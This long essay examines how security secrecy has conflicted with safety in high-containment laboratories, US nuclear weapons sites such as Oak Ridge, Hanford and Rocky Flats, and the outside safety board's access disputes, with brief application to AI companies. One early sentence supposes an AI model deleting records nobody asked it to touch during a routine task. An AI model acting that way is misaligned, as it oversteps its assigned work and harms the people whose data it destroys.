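# Conflicts between security and safety in high-containment laboratories, nuclear weapons work and AI development

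## How security measures can help or harm safety

High-containment laboratories (built to biosafety level 3 or 4 for work with dangerous pathogens), nuclear weapons plants and companies that train advanced AI models all keep things that could hurt a great many people. Safety is protection against accidents and other unintended harm, which for an AI model includes harm from its own behaviour. Security is protection against theft, sabotage, espionage and deliberate misuse.

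Security work and safety work help each other most of the time. They usually conflict over information, because security staff want few people to know the details of a hazard, while safety staff want everyone who works near a similar hazard to know them. AI companies now face this conflict, as the US government did in the Manhattan Project, the secret wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs, and again when it wrote security rules for select agents, the pathogens and toxins that a laboratory may hold only after federal registration.

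### What each one guards against

Safety fails when a laboratory technician jabs a needle through a glove and falls ill, and security fails when a colleague walks out with a vial. Such theft is a real possibility. Anthrax letters killed five people in 2001. According to a 2009 report by the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, the FBI concluded in 2008 that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a scientist at the US Army's own infectious disease institute. At a nuclear weapons plant, plutonium shavings may catch fire and contaminate a building, or an employee may smuggle plutonium out. At an AI company, a model doing a routine task may delete records that nobody asked it to touch, or an intruder may copy the model's weights, the learned numbers needed to run it.

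Accidents and deliberate attacks call for different safeguards. Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, explain why with the example of a message sent over a noisy line. The sender can attach a checksum, a number computed from the message, and the receiver can recompute it to check whether noise has garbled the message. This doesn't stop a forger, who can alter the message and compute a new checksum to match. To stop a forger, the sender needs a code computed with a secret key. A safeguard that works well against accidents may therefore be useless against an attacker, and the safeguard against the attacker works only while the key stays secret.

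The terms "safety" and "security" are used inconsistently. A saying among people who work with pathogens and toxins is that biosafety protects people from bad bugs while biosecurity protects bugs from bad people. The National Academies committee noted that even this distinction is difficult for speakers of French, German, Russian and Chinese, whose languages either lack a separate word for biosecurity or use the same word for both. WHO's *Laboratory biosecurity guidance* (2024) includes accidental loss under biosecurity, along with theft. In AI, some writers use "safety" to cover malicious use as well. Lin and colleagues prefer to distinguish the terms by intent, which is better for the present subject because a word that covers both aims makes it hard to discuss a conflict between them.

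### Measures that serve both

Some features of nuclear power plants serve both safety and security. *The Interface Between Safety and Security at Nuclear Power Plants* (2010), a report by the International Atomic Energy Agency's safety advisers, gives the example of the containment building, which holds radioactive material in after an accident and keeps attackers out. Controlled doors stop intruders and keep untrained workers away from radiation and from equipment they might damage. The entry log also lets a rescue team check that everyone has left the building. Engineers install backup systems in case of breakdowns, but these also make sabotage harder because a saboteur has to wreck several of them at once.

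Much the same is true of laboratories, where WHO lists inventory control and access restriction among the elements that biosafety and biosecurity share. A freezer count reveals a missing vial whether someone misfiled it or stole it. Restricting access means that fewer people can be infected and that outsiders have fewer people to bribe. Likewise, an AI company that lets only a few staff run an unreleased model reduces the opportunities for both theft and careless mistakes.

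### Where they pull apart

A barrier that slows down an attacker also slows down the fire brigade, and it may trap workers inside. The IAEA's advisers noted that heavy bunkering gets in the way of routine maintenance, and that a field of fire laid out for guards may cross equipment the plant needs in an emergency. Maintenance can also weaken security, since an electrician who cuts the power to an area may switch off the surveillance cameras.

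The usual example of a conflict between safety and security in laboratories is the sign on the door. Good biosafety practice calls for the sign to name the agent, list its particular hazards and give the researcher's telephone number, but all of this would also help a thief.

Designers can settle many of the physical conflicts once safety and security specialists talk to each other, for instance with a door that resists entry from outside but opens at a push from within. Conflicts over information are harder to settle. Security staff practise compartmentalization, which means giving each person only the information their own task requires, and the usual test is whether that person has a "need to know". Safety staff in the nuclear industry share their operating experience widely, so that a mishap at one plant does not happen again at another. The need-to-know test depends on the holder of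 a fact being able to tell in advance who needs it. Nobody can tell this about a newly discovered fault, because the people who most need the warning do not yet know that they have the same fault.

The IAEA's *A Systems View of Nuclear Security and Nuclear Safety* (2023), written jointly by the agency's safety and security advisers, says that the two principles only seem to conflict and that professional judgement about each kind of information can reconcile them. That is probably right for most documents, but much depends on who makes the judgement. When the judgement is wrong, security can harm safety through its effects on incident reports, outside review and the choice of people who may do the work.

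### Fewer incident reports, or fewer readers

An incident report is a record of an accident, release, loss or near miss that goes to a manager, a regulator or the public. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. According to WHO's glossary, staff need to report near misses "so systems can be improved".

Security rules can prevent that improvement by discouraging people from reporting mistakes or by restricting who can read the reports. A technician who mislays a vial for an hour has had a near miss. Under strict rules she may also have committed a security violation that could cause her to lose her access to the laboratory and her job, so she says nothing when she finds the vial. If she does report it, her manager marks the report as sensitive because it gives the vial's location, and sends it only to the few people with clearance to read it. A laboratory across the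 country with the same confusing freezer labels never hears of the incident and continues to mislay vials.

A calculation with invented numbers illustrates how withholding reports can delay warnings. Twenty sites share a hidden fault that causes an average of 0.1 near misses a year at each site, and these occur at random and at a steady rate. If the sites pool their reports, all of them can see 20 × 0.1 = 2 near misses a year, and the first warning arrives after six months on average. If each site keeps its reports to itself, it waits 1 ÷ 0.1 = 10 years on average for its first warning. The chance that a site has had no near misses after *t* years is e^(−0.1*t*), so after ten years about 37% of the sites, or roughly seven of the 20, would still be waiting.

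If the fault also causes one accident for every ten near misses, the 20 sites together will have an accident every five years on average. Without pooling, there is a two in three chance that the site with the first accident will have had no earlier near miss of its own. With pooling, the chance that the first accident comes before a near miss at any site is one in eleven. The benefit depends on staff recognising near misses and on somebody acting on the reports.

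Defenders of confidentiality can reasonably argue that people may report more readily when they know their names will not get out. Sites can also pool reports without publishing them. If fear of publicity led staff to report only one near miss in five, an open pool would collect 0.4 reports a year and the first warning would take two and a half years, against six months for a confidential pool to which everybody contributed. Even that open pool would do better than 20 sites that never share reports. How much a promise of confidentiality raises reporting is an empirical question, and the answer may well differ between a university laboratory and a weapons plant. Much also depends on which part of the report stays confidential. A safety office can remove the technician's name and the position of the freezer and still send the warning about the labels to every other laboratory.

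### Less outside review

Engineers ask outsiders to check their work because people who build something together tend to share the same ideas about how it might fail. These reviewers need documents and perhaps access to the site. If these are secret, the organisation must first arrange a security clearance or a non-disclosure agreement, which limits the possible reviewers to people it trusts, some of whom will have worked for it. The reviewers cannot publish the details of what they saw, so nobody else can check whether they missed something or whether managers ignored their findings.

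Outsiders may not even know that there is something to review. The Commission on Protecting and Reducing Government Secrecy, a US body that reported in 1997, described secrecy as a form of regulation whose extent and content the public cannot know. It argued that too much secrecy leaves policymakers less than fully informed and lets government avoid accountability. A minister or chief executive who relies on internal assurances may know as little as the public does.

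However, there is a serious argument for tight access, because theft is itself a safety disaster. A stolen pathogen is no longer held in the sealed rooms and filtered air that made it tolerable to keep, and a stolen AI model runs without its developer's safeguards and monitoring. Each additional person with access adds another possible route for theft. A safety study can also be dangerous. The IAEA's advisers gave the example of a probabilistic safety analysis, which estimates how likely various chains of failure are to end in serious damage and which a saboteur could use as instructions. For AI, Lin and colleagues make a similar point about transparency, which helps developers debug a model but may also expose its weaknesses to attackers.

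The strength of the argument depends on what there is to steal. The National Academies committee observed that a pure culture of a select agent is not a major threat on its own, because to cause mass casualties a thief would have to grow it in quantity, perhaps stabilise it, and find a way to spread it. Getting access to the culture is often the least sophisticated step. A thief who copies model weights and has enough computers to run them has much less left to do. But reviewers seldom need to take anything dangerous away. They can read documents in a guarded room or test a model on the company's own machines, so an organisation willing to pay for such arrangements can lock up the culture or the weights and still let reviewers in.

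### Fewer people allowed to do the work

Screening shrinks a workforce. It excludes some people outright, for example because of a criminal record or their nationality, while others who would pass choose different work because of the forms and months of waiting. Those who remain have more to do, and they make mistakes when they are tired. When an experienced worker retires, there may be nobody ready to take over or train newcomers. If screening also favours people of similar backgrounds, the team becomes less varied, which makes it less likely that someone will notice what the others have overlooked.

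Some evidence supports the early steps of this account. On a visit to a federally supported research centre in New England, the National Academies committee learned that most of the graduate students who began the clearance process for select agents never finished it. The committee also heard of researchers who destroyed their collections to avoid the cost and trouble of the security requirements. Neither finding shows that an accident followed. The committee worried mainly that research would be lost and that the country would know less about diseases it might have to fight.

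The case for screening rests on insiders like Ivins, if the FBI was right about him, because locks and fences do little against someone who has a key. Two of the committee's three example threats involved someone who already worked in the laboratory, either acting alone or helping others. A smaller staff also has a safety advantage, since fewer people risk infection. The number of US laboratories equipped for the most dangerous pathogens rose from five before the 2001 attacks to 15 or more, in operation or under development, by 2009, and critics in Congress and elsewhere feared that the growth would bring more accidents and more targets for thieves. But safety also requires enough trained people for the work, and screening does harm when it leaves too few.

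### Secrecy for security, for profit and to save face

Some of the secrets that organisations keep in the name of security have little to do with it. A hypothetical report on a leaking valve at a weapons plant might give the valve's position, which could help a saboteur, and its design, which could be worth money to a rival of the contractor that made it. The report might also contain a memo from a manager who dismissed two earlier warnings. An official who classifies the whole report as secret protects the nation, the contractor and the manager, and outsiders cannot tell which of the three the official meant to protect.

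President Obama's Executive Order 13526, *Classified National Security Information* (2009), barred officials from classifying information to hide lawbreaking, inefficiency or administrative error, to prevent embarrassment, or to restrain competition. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Determining if Information is RD, FRD, or TFNI* (three classes of nuclear secret) repeats those bans. It also bars using classification to withhold information "bearing solely on" the environment or on public or worker health and safety.

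Because of the word "solely", the ban no longer applies if the details of an accident at a weapons plant also give away something about materials or production rates, as they may well do. Aftergood (2011) found the principles of secrecy policy under Obama so broad that they gave officials no clear guidance on particular topics, which left room for bureaucratic self-interest to shape the decision. The Intercept (2015) described the result, with officials using secrecy to protect military plans and citizens' tax returns, but also to cover up innocent mistakes and policies that do not work.

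Private companies have even more freedom to keep secrets, because the bans apply only to government classification. A company may lawfully withhold information simply because a competitor would want it. Security and commercial motives are particularly hard to separate for an AI developer, since a description of how it trained a model could be useful to both a foreign spy and a commercial rival.

One practical test for secrecy is whether an official can say what harm disclosure would do. The 2009 order let officials classify information only if they could identify or describe the damage to national security, and required them to leave it unclassified if there was significant doubt. They also had to mark which portions of a document were secret and, where practicable, move a small amount of secret matter into a separate annex. In the valve report, the valve's position would go in the annex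 and the manager's memo would remain unclassified. The nuclear rule encourages people with access to challenge classifications they think are improper, and forbids retribution against employees who do. People without access may propose that the government declassify something, but they have to describe the information, which is difficult if they do not know it exists.

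## Secrecy and accidents in US nuclear weapons work, 1942 to 1988

Work on the atomic bomb was already compartmentalized when the Army joined the project. Quist's *Security Classification of Information* traces the practice to the National Defense Research Committee, a group of leading scientists and administrators that President Roosevelt approved in June 1940. Its members had to convince military officers that academics could keep secrets, so they imposed the need-to-know rule on themselves. The committee's secretary later judged that the rigid rules had been unnecessary, though he thought they had helped win the armed services' trust.

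The Army took charge in 1942, and General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, enforced the rule much more strictly. According to the Nuclear Museum, nobody could travel between sites without his permission. Oak Ridge, Tennessee, grew into a town of 75,000 people, most of whom did not know that its plants were enriching uranium. One woman in a laundry there held clean uniforms up to an instrument and sent back any that made it click. She learned only after the bombing of Hiroshima that she had been checking them for radiation.

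Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bomb, was a partial exception. Its director, J. Robert Oppenheimer, insisted on weekly meetings where the senior scientists could discuss each other's problems. Wellerstein's *Documents from Restricted Data* describes a memo in which Oppenheimer sought a compromise between the free exchange his scientists wanted and the rules Groves wanted.

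Secrecy did bring some security. In 1940, before the Army was involved, American scientists held back a measurement showing that graphite would work well in a reactor. German scientists got similar measurements wrong and turned to heavy water, which they never had enough of. Compartmentalization had a more mixed record. The Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 "Leaks"* (2014) reports that the Manhattan Project generated more than 1,500 leak investigations. The need-to-know rule also did little to stop Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos who spied for the Soviet Union, because his job gave him a need to know.

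Congress wrote the wartime rules into law in the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, which created a category called restricted data. The category covered all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing fissionable material, and using that material for power, except data that the new Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) decided it could safely publish. Anyone who disclosed restricted data intending to injure the United States could face the death penalty. In the same section, Congress told the AEC to encourage the "free interchange of ideas and criticisms".

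Officials call restricted data "born classified" because it is restricted from the moment somebody produces it. The 2009 executive order requires an official to identify the damage disclosure could cause before classifying other secrets, but restricted data needs no such finding. It can include the work of private citizens who have never had a government contract. On a literal reading, an engineer who calculated how much enriched uranium a tank could safely hold created restricted data by writing down the answer. The 1954 Act strengthened the AEC's duty to declassify, but its definition of restricted data still covered the production of nuclear material, as the CIA's *Excerpts from the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, as Amended* (1982) records.

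### Enriched uranium at Oak Ridge

When a neutron splits a nucleus of uranium-235, the nucleus releases two or three more neutrons. If enough uranium-235 is close together, these split other nuclei and a chain reaction begins. Outside a bomb this rarely causes much of an explosion, but the burst of radiation can kill people nearby. Water increases the danger because it slows neutrons, and slow neutrons are much better at splitting uranium-235.

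The physicist Richard Feynman worked at Los Alamos as a young man and, some three decades later, described what had happened at Oak Ridge in *Los Alamos From Below*. According to Feynman, Los Alamos kept sending Oak Ridge instructions for measuring the uranium-235 in its samples, but the measurements kept coming out wrong. Emilio Segrè, another Los Alamos physicist, asked to visit. The Army objected that its policy was to keep Los Alamos information in one place, but he went. He saw workers wheeling a large bottle of uranium nitrate solution and asked whether they would handle it the same way once it was purified, and they saw no reason not to.

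The Army knew that a bomb needed about 20 kilograms of purified uranium and that the plant would never hold that much, so it concluded that there was no risk. The officers responsible didn't know that a chain reaction needs much less uranium in water. Feynman said that it needs less than a tenth of the amount, then corrected himself to a hundredth. The accepted minimum today for uranium-235 in water is about 0.8 kilograms, or a twenty-fifth of the Army's figure.

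Oppenheimer had one group at Los Alamos calculate safe limits for solutions and Feynman's group do the same for dry powder. Feynman then flew to Oak Ridge with the results and found the plant in a worse state than Segrè had reported, with many boxes of material in one room and many more on the other side of the wall. Neutrons pass through walls, so a storekeeper could have kept to a limit for his own room and still helped to cause an accident.

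Workers could reduce the danger simply by adding cadmium to the solutions to absorb neutrons and keeping the boxes further apart. A colonel wanted Feynman to give these instructions without explaining the physics. Feynman replied that people could not follow such rules unless they understood them, and that Los Alamos would not accept responsibility for the plant's safety unless he could explain. Oppenheimer had given him that last argument to use in an emergency. The colonel thought about it for five minutes and agreed to let him explain.

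The engineers at Oak Ridge then set up groups to do their own calculations and began redesigning the plant so that no single stuck valve could let uranium build up. When Feynman came back some months later to check the drawings, he could not read them. He pointed at a symbol, hoping to find out whether it was a valve, and asked what would happen if it stuck. The engineers traced the pipes and found a fault. They were able to find it because they now knew what to look for, and a rule about spacing boxes alone would not have helped them.

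Feynman's account calls for some caution, because it's a good story and he plainly enjoyed telling it. Quist says only that a chain-reaction accident "allegedly almost occurred" at Y-12, one of the Oak Ridge plants, because of compartmentalization. The National Park Service confirms that Feynman worked briefly on nuclear safety at Oak Ridge, but not how close the plant came to an accident. Feynman's claim that it would have blown up is probably too strong. By his own account, Oak Ridge had only tiny amounts of enriched uranium when Segrè visited, so most of the danger lay in what the plant was about to do. Still, the link between secrecy and the hazard is unusually direct. The workers' plans were dangerous because the Army had withheld a fact from them, and they changed the plans once they learned it.

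Knowing the physics was not enough to prevent accidents. Harry Daghlian in 1945 and Louis Slotin in 1946 received fatal doses of radiation in experiments done by hand at Los Alamos, where everyone involved understood chain reactions. In June 1958, at the Y-12 plant, where the hazard was well known by then, enriched uranium solution drained into a drum and started a chain reaction that exposed eight workers to radiation.

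### Keeping harm from the public

The AEC took over from the Army in January 1947 and inherited reports on hospital patients whom project doctors had injected with plutonium. A senior Army doctor had just recommended declassifying one of them, but in February an AEC official refused because the government might face "a devastating lawsuit". President Clinton appointed the Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments (ACHRE) in 1994. The committee, which reported in 1995, found the refusal among previously classified papers at Oak Ridge.

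In a memo of 17 April 1947, an AEC colonel, O. G. Haywood, extended the refusal to cover any document about experiments on humans that "might have adverse effect on public opinion or result in legal suits". Officials were to classify such documents as secret, according to the memo's text in the Deseret News (1994). The public first saw the memo in 1994. Scientific directors at Argonne National Laboratory had thought in 1947 that releasing the plutonium reports would not harm the national interest.

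It is harder to say how much this secrecy harmed safety. A fuller 1950 report on plutonium became the basis for widespread safety procedures, although the public could not get it until 1971, so at least some of the people who needed the data had it. The patients had less protection. In 1947 the AEC's general manager set conditions for experiments on patients, including their informed consent, but ACHRE found that the AEC had barely distributed these rules among its own researchers.

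Secrecy also kept from workers information they might have used to press for protection from hazards. A second article in the Deseret News (1994) quotes a 1948 memo arguing against the release of a radiation study, partly because labour unions could use it to demand extra pay for hazardous work. In September 1947 an AEC medical adviser had proposed that every document with information on known medical or public health hazards be classified as confidential, according to ACHRE. Neither document proves that a particular worker fell ill for lack of a warning.

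### The releases at Hanford

Hanford, in Washington state, made plutonium in reactors and extracted it by dissolving the used fuel in acid. This released iodine-131, a radioactive gas that collects in the thyroid. According to ACHRE, Hanford's stacks released nearly 685,000 curies (a curie is 37 billion radioactive decays per second) of radioactive iodine from 1944 to 1947.

Secrecy hindered emergency planning from the start. During the war, Du Pont, which ran Hanford, proposed a practice evacuation. Groves refused, saying that any such exercise would cause "a complete breakdown in the security of the project". In 1946 a Hanford biologist posed as an expert from the Department of Agriculture to measure iodine in the thyroids of farm animals. Two security agents went with him to help distract the farmers, who did not learn what the readings were for.

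The release now known as the Green Run took place on 3 December 1949. The Air Force wanted to practise detecting the gases that Soviet plutonium plants would give off, but Hanford's normal emissions were by then too low to give a good signal. Operators therefore dissolved fuel that had cooled for only 16 days, rather than the usual 90 to 100. Iodine-131 loses half its radioactivity every eight days, so this fuel held about 600 times as much of it as fuel cooled for 90 days. The operators also did not use the scrubbers, which normally removed about 90% of the iodine from the exhaust.

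The stack released about 8,000 curies of iodine-131. *Nuclear Health and Safety* (1993), a report by GAO, the investigative arm of Congress, put the total release of radioactive material at almost 28,000 curies. The weather was worse than the planners had hoped, and the plume stayed over the area for several days. Readings on vegetation reached 400 times the level then thought safe for livestock. Hanford's manager, Herbert Parker, called the risk to personnel negligible but reported that his safety staff would resist a repeat. Nearby residents were not told until February 1986, when the Department of Energy, which had taken over the weapons plants, released 19,000 pages of Hanford documents at the request of activists.

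The government had a reasonable case for hiding the purpose of the Green Run, since the Soviet Union could have used that knowledge to find ways to mask its plants. ACHRE pointed out, however, that hiding the purpose of a risk is different from hiding how it is created or that it exists. The government could perhaps have told people to stay indoors without saying why the gas was there. Such a warning would not have covered the main danger, because scientists did not yet know that children took in most of their iodine-131 through milk. The gain to security is also doubtful, since ACHRE found no reference to the Green Run in the Air Force's classified histories of atomic intelligence.

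Most of the iodine-131 that Hanford released came from ordinary production. The National Park Service puts the total at 739,000 curies between 1944 and 1972, of which the Green Run was about 1%. The main causes of the releases were wartime haste and ignorance of how iodine spreads. By 1949 Hanford had cut its daily emissions to a thousandth of their wartime peak while remaining just as secret. Secrecy therefore did little to cause the releases, but because of it people nearby could not object or take precautions.

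The secrecy continued after the war. In 1954 Parker warned that contamination might make it necessary to close parts of the Columbia River to fishing. Hanford published no contamination figures and gave no warning about the fish until many years later, because officials feared bad publicity and feared that an enemy could use the figures to work out how much plutonium the site was making.

Sources disagree about how much illness the Green Run caused. The Park Service says it left many people downwind with long-term health problems, while ACHRE judged that the likely effects were too small to distinguish from disease with other causes. In 2002 scientists at the Fred Hutchinson Cancer Research Center finished a large study of people exposed as children to radioactive iodine from Hanford and found no link between dose and thyroid disease. ACHRE had predicted in 1995 that many residents would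 not believe any federally funded study, because the government had deceived them for so long. It also judged that the damage from secrecy and later dishonesty was greater than the probable physical harm from the radiation, according to its report as quoted in the American Institute of Physics' *Panel Releases Report on Human Radiation Experiments* (1995).

### The Rocky Flats fires

The Rocky Flats plant, near Denver, shaped plutonium into the cores of nuclear weapons. Plutonium shavings can catch fire on their own in air, so workers handled the metal through gloves fixed to sealed boxes. On 11 September 1957, plutonium ignited in one of these boxes. The fire spread into the exhaust system and burned through the filters meant to keep plutonium out of the air. A later reconstruction for Colorado's health department estimated that 11 to 36 curies of plutonium escaped, or very roughly 160 to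 510 grams. Officials acknowledged the fire at the time but told the public that no significant contamination had spread.

On 11 May 1969 a larger fire swept through connected lines of glove boxes in another building. It caused tens of millions of dollars in damage, and the clean-up took about two years. Far less plutonium escaped this time, probably under a tenth of a curie. But the fire was impossible to hide, and it led two Colorado scientists, Edward Martell and Stewart Poet, to test the soil outside the fence. They found more plutonium than the fire could explain. In 1970 the AEC and Dow Chemical, which ran the plant, had to account for it, and they attributed it chiefly to drums of contaminated oil that had leaked for years. The public thus began to learn about the earlier contamination, including the 1957 escape, some 13 years after it happened.

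Secrecy was only one cause of the second fire. The plant's managers knew all about the first fire, which their investigators had studied. *Making a Real Killing* (Ackland, 1999), a history of the plant, describes the pressure to keep up weapons production. The connected lines helped production but also let the fire spread easily. Much of the fuel was pressed-wood and plastic shielding that the plant had installed to protect workers from radiation. An independent fire inspector might have objected, but the AEC both ran the weapons programme and regulated its safety. An agency can regulate itself badly without secrecy, but secrecy made it easier for this arrangement to go unchallenged.

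### Accident records and weapon design

Sandia National Laboratories designs the non-nuclear parts of US weapons, including the switches and circuits that should stop a bomb from going off in a crash or fire. Its engineers needed to know what happened to bombs in accidents, but Eric Schlosser's *Command and Control* (2013) reports that compartmentalization kept many of the armed services' accident records from them. The Pentagon's public list had 32 serious accidents between 1950 and 1980. Schlosser obtained documents showing that by 1968 at least 1,200 weapons had been involved in what officials called significant accidents and incidents, though most of these were much less serious than those on the public list.

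The details in such records matter more than the total number of accidents. In 1968 the Defense Department set a standard that a weapon in an accident should have less than a one in a million chance of a nuclear explosion. Even 1,200 independent accidents without an explosion would only show, with 95% confidence, that the chance was below about 3 ÷ 1,200, or one in 400. But engineers can learn from the records which parts fail. When a bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, in January 1961, one of its two hydrogen bombs went through most of the steps towards detonation as it fell. A Sandia engineer who reviewed the case in 1969 concluded that a single low-voltage switch had prevented a catastrophe. His memo did not become public until 2013.

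Sandia's engineers found a good solution while working under classification. They put the parts that fire the detonators behind a barrier that keeps out stray electricity. A "strong link" in the barrier lets electricity through only after it receives a particular pattern of signals, which an accident is very unlikely to produce. A "weak link" inside is built to fail early in a fire, disabling the bomb before the barrier gives way. The first bomb with the full system entered service in 1977. Weapons designers also developed explosives that are much harder to set off by fire or impact. No US nuclear weapon has ever produced an accidental nuclear explosion, and people who worked in secret deserve at least some of the credit.

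Getting the devices into existing weapons took far longer. In 1974 a Sandia vice president, Glenn Fowler, warned the AEC in writing that many weapons in the stockpile fell short of modern safety standards and needed to be replaced or modified. According to Schlosser, the armed services were reluctant to spend money on old weapons when they wanted new ones. The officials in charge had Fowler's warning, but secrecy kept the argument among a few people, several of whom had other priorities. In May 1990 *The Washington Post* reported the laboratories' concerns about a short-range missile that bombers carried on alert. Within weeks, about 16 years after Fowler's letter, the defence secretary ordered the missile off those aircraft. The end of the Cold War made that decision easier, so publicity may not have been the only cause.

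In December 1990 a panel of three physicists, chaired by Sidney Drell, reported to the House Armed Services Committee on the safety of the stockpile. New computer models had shown that some warheads carried a greater risk of accidental nuclear explosion than designers had believed. Only about half the weapons had the modern electrical safety system, and about a quarter had the less sensitive explosive. The panel also worried about the Trident II submarine missile, whose warheads sat close to rocket fuel that could detonate. Some of these findings depended on computing power that earlier designers lacked, so greater openness would not have produced them in 1970.

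Scott Sagan's *The Limits of Safety* (1993) describes a related problem in the military units that handled the weapons. Sagan found from declassified records that officers had reasons to play down mishaps that might damage their careers or their service's reputation, and that secrecy made this easier, so the same lessons had to be learned again. His evidence concerns the armed forces more than the laboratories, but the accident reports that Sandia needed came from those units.

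### Disclosures in the late 1980s

The Hanford papers of 1986 began a series of disclosures. That October, the House Subcommittee on Energy Conservation and Power announced a staff report on the human experiments in *Markey Releases Report on Three Decades of Radiation Experiments on U.S. Citizens* (1986). In 1988, congressional investigators made public a Du Pont memo listing about 30 serious incidents since the 1950s at the Savannah River reactors in South Carolina, which made material for weapons. Energy Department headquarters said that it had not known about many of them, and blamed a habit of secrecy going back to the Manhattan Project. If that was true, the regulator as well as the public had been uninformed because of secrecy.

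Outside scientists had also had trouble studying the workforce. The first adequate study of disease among weapons workers began only in the mid-1960s. When the researchers reported signs of extra cancers, other experts disputed the results, and the government denied the researchers further access to the data. The findings may have been wrong, but nobody else could easily check them while the government controlled the records.

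In 1987 a National Academies study of the weapons reactors found that the Energy Department relied almost entirely on its contractors to identify safety problems. Congress created an outside safety board for the weapons sites in 1988. In 1989 the Academies published *The Nuclear Weapons Complex*, a study of how the department managed health, safety and the environment. It described ageing plants, a department that lacked the technical staff to supervise its contractors, and confusion over who was responsible for safety. Declassifying every document would not have fixed the plants or the staff shortage. But the 1989 committee could visit the sites and publish its criticisms in an unclassified book while the weapon designs remained secret.

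## An outside safety board for nuclear weapons sites, 1988 to the present

Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (DNFSB) in September 1988 as a permanent body, unlike a National Academies committee, which disbands once it has reported. The president appoints its five members, and the Senate confirms them. According to GAO's *Nuclear Safety* (2020), the board had about 90 staff in 2019 and oversaw more than 150 facilities at ten sites. The energy secretary still runs these facilities and regulates their safety, as the AEC did at the time of the Rocky Flats fires, but the board can tell the secretary and the public what it thinks is wrong.

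Congress kept the plants secret but required the secretary to give the board "ready access" to any places, people and information it considered necessary. The secretary could refuse access only to a person who lacked a security clearance or did not need the access for their duties. The department itself grants clearances to board staff who work on weapons matters, usually at the Q level, which can cover top-secret weapons data.

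In 2020 the board had ten posts for full-time resident inspectors, two at each of five sites: Hanford, Los Alamos, Y-12, Savannah River, and Pantex in Texas, where workers assemble and take apart nuclear weapons. The inspectors watch the daily work and write unclassified weekly reports, which the board posts on its website. The board also takes complaints from workers, who might otherwise have no outsider they could lawfully tell about a problem in a classified job. One set of complaints, about how contractors checked the quality of safety components for Pantex, led to an investigation that identified 19 possible improvements in October 2025.

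The board can't write rules, issue fines or stop work. Its main power is to send the secretary a formal recommendation. The secretary must accept or reject it, publish the reasons and report them to Congress, and must produce a plan for carrying out any recommendation accepted. In February 2019, the board warned of several unlikely but serious hazards at Pantex. *DNFSB Locked Out of Meetings at Nuke Sites After DOE Order* (Leone, 2019) lists some of them: cracks in a tool for lifting explosives out of one type of warhead, a worker tripping and crushing parts of a bomb, and lightning striking a warhead as it is moved between buildings. The board named the weapons involved without revealing how they worked. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which runs the department's weapons programme, accepted the recommendation and had already changed its safety guidelines to address the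 risk of workers falling.

The board's recommendations can also remain unresolved for years. In 2012 the board asked the department to decontaminate a building at Savannah River where a fire could expose more than 1,000 workers to radiation thousands of times above the recommended annual limit. Six years later the board was still not satisfied, according to ProPublica's *Nuclear safety board slams energy department plan to weaken oversight* (2018).

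In December 1993, Energy Secretary Hazel O'Leary tried a different remedy for secrecy, beginning an openness initiative and disclosing 204 previously unannounced nuclear tests. Declassifying so much material risked releasing secrets by mistake, and in 1998 Congress ordered new checks for weapons data in papers awaiting release. Inspectors with security clearances largely avoid that risk because they can read documents that remain classified.

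### Order 140.1

For two decades the department dealt with the board under a manual that the two agencies had first developed together in 1996. The manual required the department's staff to cooperate fully with the board. On 14 May 2018 the department replaced the manual with Order 140.1, which it had written without the board. The board's chairman had received a draft less than three weeks earlier.

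In DNFSB's *Public Hearing on the Department of Energy's Order 140.1*, the board's staff identified four main changes under the order. The department now defined "public health and safety" as the safety of people beyond the site boundary, which left out the workers closest to the plutonium. The board had less access to facilities where an accident would have only local effects. Officials could withhold drafts and exclude board staff from meetings where a decision was still under discussion. Contractors, who do most of the work at the sites, had to pass the board's requests to a departmental liaison and could answer only when the liaison told them to.

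GAO also found that the order repeated the legal duty to provide access but dropped the words "as the Board considers necessary". Without those words, the department rather than the board would decide what the inspectors needed to see, much as the Army had once decided for the workers at Oak Ridge.

The department had some reasonable complaints. The old manual stated that the board could accept or reject the department's plans for carrying out the board's recommendations, a power Congress never gave it. In 2017 the directors of the national laboratories complained that the board had in practice become the regulator of all the department's operations, including some that had nothing to do with nuclear weapons. Dan Brouillette, then the deputy secretary, testified in 2018 that the manual had blurred the line between the department's job of running and regulating the sites and the board's job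 of advising it. The department also wanted to cut costs, as part of a government-wide effort to reduce regulation.

None of these complaints was about leaks. Protecting secrets doesn't explain why the department excluded workers or lower-hazard buildings from the board's remit, because the inspectors held clearances and the building where a worker might breathe in plutonium is not necessarily the one with the most secrets. The order makes more sense as an attempt to limit the board's influence.

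### The closed meetings at Pantex

Before anyone services a nuclear weapon at Pantex, a group of experts from the weapons laboratories, the plant and NNSA looks for weaknesses in the procedure. They hear briefings, watch demonstrations, deliberate and then write a report. The board's staff had observed these reviews, including the deliberations, since at least 1993. In 2018 an NNSA official told the staff they could no longer attend the deliberations.

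Joyce Connery, a board member, said in April 2019 that officials at a site she did not name had refused to let staff into certain meetings "two times in a row", as Leone reported. That October the board directed its staff to attend every phase of the Pantex reviews anyway. On 13 April 2020 the NNSA official chairing one review barred the resident inspector from its deliberations. The official wrote in an email that the reason was compliance with Order 140.1, according to ExchangeMonitor's *NNSA Cites Order 140.1 in Blocking DNFSB From Pantex Meeting* (2020). By then Congress had changed the law to prohibit such restrictions, but the department had not yet replaced the order.

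One reason to close deliberations is that an expert who is unsure about a procedure may be less willing to admit it in front of an inspector. But those doubts are also what an inspector most needs to hear, since the group may settle them, or talk itself out of them, before it writes anything down. The board's staff had attended the deliberations for 25 years, long enough for the department to have noticed if they were making people less candid. GAO found that the department gave no reasoned explanation for ending the practice. Ten days after the exclusion, NNSA's head let the staff back in on a trial basis, strictly as observers, and kept the right to close some sessions to them and other outsiders.

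The order also slowed responses to routine document requests. At Savannah River, NNSA's office had five senior managers review each document before it went to the board's headquarters. The department's clean-up office at the same site let contractors reply directly as long as they kept it informed. Between January 2017 and July 2020, the clean-up office received about 3,700 requests and NNSA about 550, yet NNSA's typical response time rose by more than the clean-up office's. At Los Alamos, the clean-up office sent every document through a central approver, while NNSA usually let contractors reply directly. If the secrecy of weapons work had been the main cause of the delays, NNSA should have had the slower process at both sites.

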